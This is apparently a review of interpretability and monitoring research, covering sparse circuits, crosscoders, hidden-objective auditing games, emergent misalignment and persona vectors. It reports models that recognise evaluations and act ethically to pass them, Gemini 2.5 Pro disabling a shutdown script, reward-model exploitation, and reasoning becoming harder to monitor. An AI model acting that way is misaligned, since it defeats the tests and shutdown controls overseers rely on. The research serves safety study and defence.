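Nanda replied on the forum in May, in a personal capacity. He did not expect current lines of research, whether interpretability or black-box methods, to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get such safeguards. He first presented the post as a rebuttal of that claim, which he attributed to Amodei's essay, but he added a correction after rereading the essay and finding that it did not explicitly go that far.

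His reasons for doubting interpretability were, in order:

1. The tools miss things. SAEs and transcoders make errors, and researchers can misread what they find or explain only a fraction of a behaviour.
2. Progress is hard to measure without a ground truth, so researchers have to use proxies of varying quality.
3. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy special cases. Nanda guessed that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but he wasn't sure.
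4. Absence is hard to prove. Someone who finds no mechanism for deception may have overlooked it, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%.
5. The methods may not scale. Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones. Nanda thought this was solvable, but probably only with a lot of AI labour, which would add errors of its own.
6. A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools cannot read it.

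The fourth reason matters most for Amodei's scan. Nanda thought interpretability might well show that a particular model is deceptive, but that a search that found nothing would be little evidence that the model was not deceptive. Lindsey and colleagues had acknowledged this limit in their own tool. It was unclear whether better tools could change this.

One commenter proposed getting around the problem by understanding 99.9% of a model and running only that part, which would leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations covered at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. A third worried that SAE reconstructions could carry hidden information in the exact strengths of their latents, so researchers might not understand even the part they kept. The proposal makes sense in principle, but nobody has come near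 the level of understanding it requires.

Nanda was not very confident in his forecast. He said he could not reason well about what would happen if large numbers of human-level AIs did the research. They might find a new approach, or simply inspect every SAE latent in detail. He also argued that safeguards that work only on earlier, weaker systems would still be worth having.

He therefore proposed a portfolio of imperfect safeguards. Linear probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and when one fires, it could trigger a more intensive check. SAEs and transcoders might support slower audits. Interpretability could also strengthen behavioural tests, for instance by steering a model so that it does not recognise a test. Even a method no more accurate than the others would help if it made different mistakes. But a model capable of hiding its reasoning might defeat several safeguards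 at once.

Nanda thought an easier gain would come from having a second model read the first one's chain of thought. He accepted that written reasoning can be misleading. Circuit tracing had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from an answer it was supposed to reach and making up an intermediate result to fit. But he thought a model would probably have to write down its intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability.

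That limit has since moved. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that monitoring will become harder as models scale.

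### Gao's defence of the ambitious aim

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, which he described as his personal opinion. He compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the conclusions drawn from it can be wrong. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thought mechanistic understanding would help most where two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is scheming and that it isn't.

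His other main reason was that AGI will probably look very different from today's models, and a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to know whether it will carry over to future systems.

Google DeepMind's team had turned to proxy tasks partly to get clear feedback. Gao replied that ambitious work has good feedback too, because researchers can set strict tests for their explanations. To test the description of a latent, for example, they can predict its activations from the description alone, put the predictions into the model and see whether performance drops. To test an explanation of a circuit, the group of connected parts that carries out a behaviour, they can use causal scrubbing. They swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and check whether the behaviour persists.

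Gao said that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. He saw this as room for progress. But when every technique scores zero, a test cannot show which is better, so for now researchers have to use weaker tests.

### What the sparse circuits showed

Gao's main evidence was his own team's work from the month before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new models to be less tangled, rather than trying to untangle an existing one. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for researchers to trace.

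The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

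In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, and another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The complete circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections.

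Another task was to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. The model averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treated a high average as a sign of a nested list. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than the small size of the circuits, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had yet seen.

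This approach has severe limits. The sparse models have to be trained from scratch, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day's work each.

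The search also began from a known task. The components of the bracket circuit had at least 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. Researchers looking for deception may have no such examples.

To extend the method to existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to write the other mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary and suggests using bridges to study a narrow subject in a large model, such as deception or refusal, without trying to explain the whole model.

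Later work has extended the results for sparse models but has not closed the gap to dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Is full understanding possible?

In the leading reply to Gao's post, a commenter asked what "full understanding" would mean. The commenter thought the goal was unattainable if one person had to answer any question about an AI without delegating to another system, because the AI contains more detail about the world than a person can hold. Unlimited time for each question would not help, because the person would still have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model undermined the answer. Gao might settle for good but inconclusive arguments. But self-repair makes even those difficult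 in practice, and the commenter did not see why that aim would still count as ambitious rather than pragmatic.

The objection is a good argument against using complete understanding to rule out deception. It is a weaker argument against Gao's case for the research, because the bracket circuit was useful without a complete account of the model. The commenter wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, and thought many of them were more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems.

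Another commenter argued for going beyond partial tools, because developers who use a warning signal to decide how to train a model may end up with one that still has the problem but no longer triggers the signal. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter thought the existing projects could lead to that understanding given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, which is also roughly what Amodei assumes in his timetable.

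*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also posted in December 2025, proposes a middle course of training AI assistants to interpret models. The assistant learns a task that should require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. In the post's main example, Predictive Concept Decoders, one part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part uses only that list to answer people's questions. The post calls this approach ambitious because the assistant should come closer to a complete understanding with more training, and pragmatic because people can often check the answers.

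The approach avoids the limits of human memory by accepting the delegation that Gao's critic had ruled out. People could read the list of concepts but would have to trust the assistant to choose the right ones. Deception is a hard case for this kind of training. If a deceptive tendency never affected the outputs in the training data, noticing it would not improve the assistant's predictions, so the assistant could learn to ignore it. One commenter suggested testing such assistants on out-of-distribution prompts, which might expose some of these gaps.

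## What audits, model comparisons and persona studies showed

To test whether interpretability can expose a hidden goal, researchers need a model they know has one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, then asked teams who did not know its flaw to investigate it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

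### The auditing game

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can earn higher scores by exploiting them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained their model on documents describing such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned the hidden objective, a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

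Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour.

The three winning teams had two advantages, so their success does not show that they needed to look inside the model. Marks later said that semantic search, which looks for text similar in meaning to a query, had been a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised.

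Google DeepMind's team thought the study was great work but raised a related problem. A small fraction of the data the teams received was the suspicious documents that had planted the objective, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate semantic search. A goal that emerged by accident in ordinary training might have no such documents behind it. The game therefore shows that SAEs can lead people to a hidden objective, but not whether they would when a text search could not.

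### A model that recognised its tests

When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, it found a problem that nobody had planted. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. More realistic tests are hard to write, partly because the model can detect text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make them.

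Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that representations of "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These representations were also active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, describes how the researchers then steered the model using SAE latents related to testing and vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as one that called the scenario fiction and one that called it real.

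When researchers suppressed the model's evaluation awareness, it mentioned being tested less often and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The SAE latents helped show what training had changed, but they were no better than a simple steering vector at changing the behaviour.

The rise might also have occurred because the vector carries concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case steering with it could make a model misbehave that otherwise never would. Google DeepMind's team doubted this but said it was important to check. It also reported that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail. The model may still have recognised the tests without saying so, or the vector that did increase blackmail may have changed more than evaluation awareness. The steering result is a good reason to distrust the 0% score, but the 8% is not an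 estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

Anthropic continued to use the technique in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting evaluation awareness in that model modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in real life than it appears in tests, or that asking whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case steering makes it worse at doing so. thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation was right. He also noted that steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had little effect on awareness it did not write down.

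Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, and deception rose more in Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

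### When reading the reasoning was enough

Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model worked through maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each new one. Before finishing the set, it saw a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was also in the terminal, and sometimes did so even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

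The team started with the model's chain of thought because methods that use internals took a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size. The reasoning showed that Gemini had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and that it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation without examining its internals.

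The explanation is more than plausible because the team used it to predict the new prompt's effect and then checked the prediction. But it may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, and DeepMind's team could not investigate because those models are closed. The approach also requires reasoning that people can read, which the AI Security Institute has since found to be less dependable in newer models.

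### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers worried about what a particular round of training did to a model may not need to explain everything in the model. Model diffing compares two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning typically uses far less computing power than the original training, so there should be less to explain.

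One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. It resembles an SAE, but reads the activations of both models on the same text and learns one list of latents for the two. Each latent *j* has a single strength *fⱼ* and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{c}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{c}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

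Here "base" is the original model and "chat" is the version fine-tuned for conversation. The crosscoder does not use a latent to rebuild the base model's activations if the latent's base direction has length zero. Researchers had interpreted these "chat-only" latents as concepts that fine-tuning created.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these concepts were in the base model too. They traced the error to the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

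$$f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The penalty can shrink a base direction to zero when the concept is present but weaker in the base model. It also does not favor representing a shared concept with one shared latent over two separate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept has strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared latent incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent together incur 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4. The researchers found such pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with identical directions.

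To detect false chat-only latents, the researchers measured how much of each one helped explain the base model's activations. A latent that belonged only to the chat model should have helped little. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, so two separate latents use two of the available places and a shared latent uses one. Most of its chat-only latents passed, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several grounds for refusing a request.

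Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the change in behaviour the crosscoder captured. They added its reconstruction of the difference between the base and chat models' activations to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. This closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. Over full responses, though, the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured.

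Surprisingly, a much simpler intervention did as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. The researchers used the chat model's real activations only at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and kept the base model's everywhere else. This showed that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated at those markers, while the latents suggested what some of it is about. The same researchers later trained an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations, which closed 88% of the gap.

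Researchers can use that difference without training a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the result at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model repeat what it has just received. They also used the averages as steering vectors. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "options", and when steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about high-growth stocks.

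The researchers gave this information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned in fine-tuning. A second agent had only ordinary answers from the models. Both could also put questions to the original and fine-tuned versions, up to a limit:

| Agent | Questions allowed | Identified the broad aim | Scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
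| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is one of the year's clearest improvements over a black-box baseline, but the researchers suspect that the task was too easy. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can do better by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the broad topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

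They therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may make interpretability tools look more effective than they are. Mixing in other training data can help, but it can also weaken the planted flaw, as it did in a small Llama model.

### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In 2025, researchers studied emergent misalignment, a surprising effect of narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues had found that a model trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* gives examples such as fantasizing about world domination and choosing Hitler as an ideal dinner guest. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggests bank robbery to someone who needs money quickly.

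Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for the cause. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations from text used in the model's original training, guessing that the relevant concepts had formed there. Then they took the following steps:

1. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen.
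2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the 10 to see whether the bad behaviour receded.
4. They read the texts on which each latent was most active.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, more completely in some than in others. Several of the other latents were related to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that the model learns many characters from its original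 training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning it to give wrong car advice would then strengthen a bad character, because that makes the wrong advice more likely, and the character also behaves badly on other topics.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, though that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

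The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before behavioural tests showed any misalignment. Those tests first detected it at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had ranked the latents using many of the same misaligned models. Better evidence is that the latent was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive.

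This is better evidence for SAEs than the probing tests because the researchers did not know in advance which concept to look for. Nothing about insecure code would have led them to collect examples of fictional villains and train a probe on them. Wang and colleagues say the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test and that they progressed faster with it than with simpler activation-based methods, though they base this on their experience rather than a scored comparison.

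The chain of thought offered a similar clue. When the researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to give bad answers, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character. GPT-4o writes no such reasoning before it answers, so the SAE provided evidence that the researchers could not have found by reading a chain of thought.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, not the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. But a person who didn't know what to look for would then have had to recognise that those latents were important.

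A follow-up addressed another weakness, which is that the latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared good and bad answers from a single model to the same prompts. For each latent they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if they removed the latent's contribution:

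$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **d***ᵢ* is the latent's direction, **a** is the activation, **ā** is its average over many prompts, and **g** describes how a small change in the activation would affect the model's error in predicting the answer. A latent scores highly if it makes the answer more likely and is unusually active on the prompt. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. One latent, linked to outrage and extreme political language, ranked first for both emergent misalignment and a separate problem in which a model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

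Later work suggests that the persona finding extends beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE comparison on four open models. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Fine-tuning on bad data also suppressed latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar effect in OpenAI's own models. Strengthening the latent whose activity had fallen most reduced misalignment to below 1%.

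### Persona vectors

Researchers who already know which trait they are worried about don't need an SAE. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues working with Anthropic, used a largely automatic procedure that started from a written description of a trait such as sycophancy. A language model turned the description into pairs of opposing instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and wrote questions that might bring it out. The researchers then computed an ordinary steering vector from answers that showed the trait and answers that did not.

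To stop a model from becoming sycophantic, the researchers also added the sycophancy vector to its activations while it trained on the bad data, then removed the vector when training ended. Because the vector already pushed the model towards sycophancy, training put less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

Google DeepMind's team considers this kind of intervention exciting because it can change what a model learns without changing the data. But it expects any such method to fail under enough training pressure. It also says researchers must always compare these methods with simply getting better data, which it calls an extremely strong baseline.
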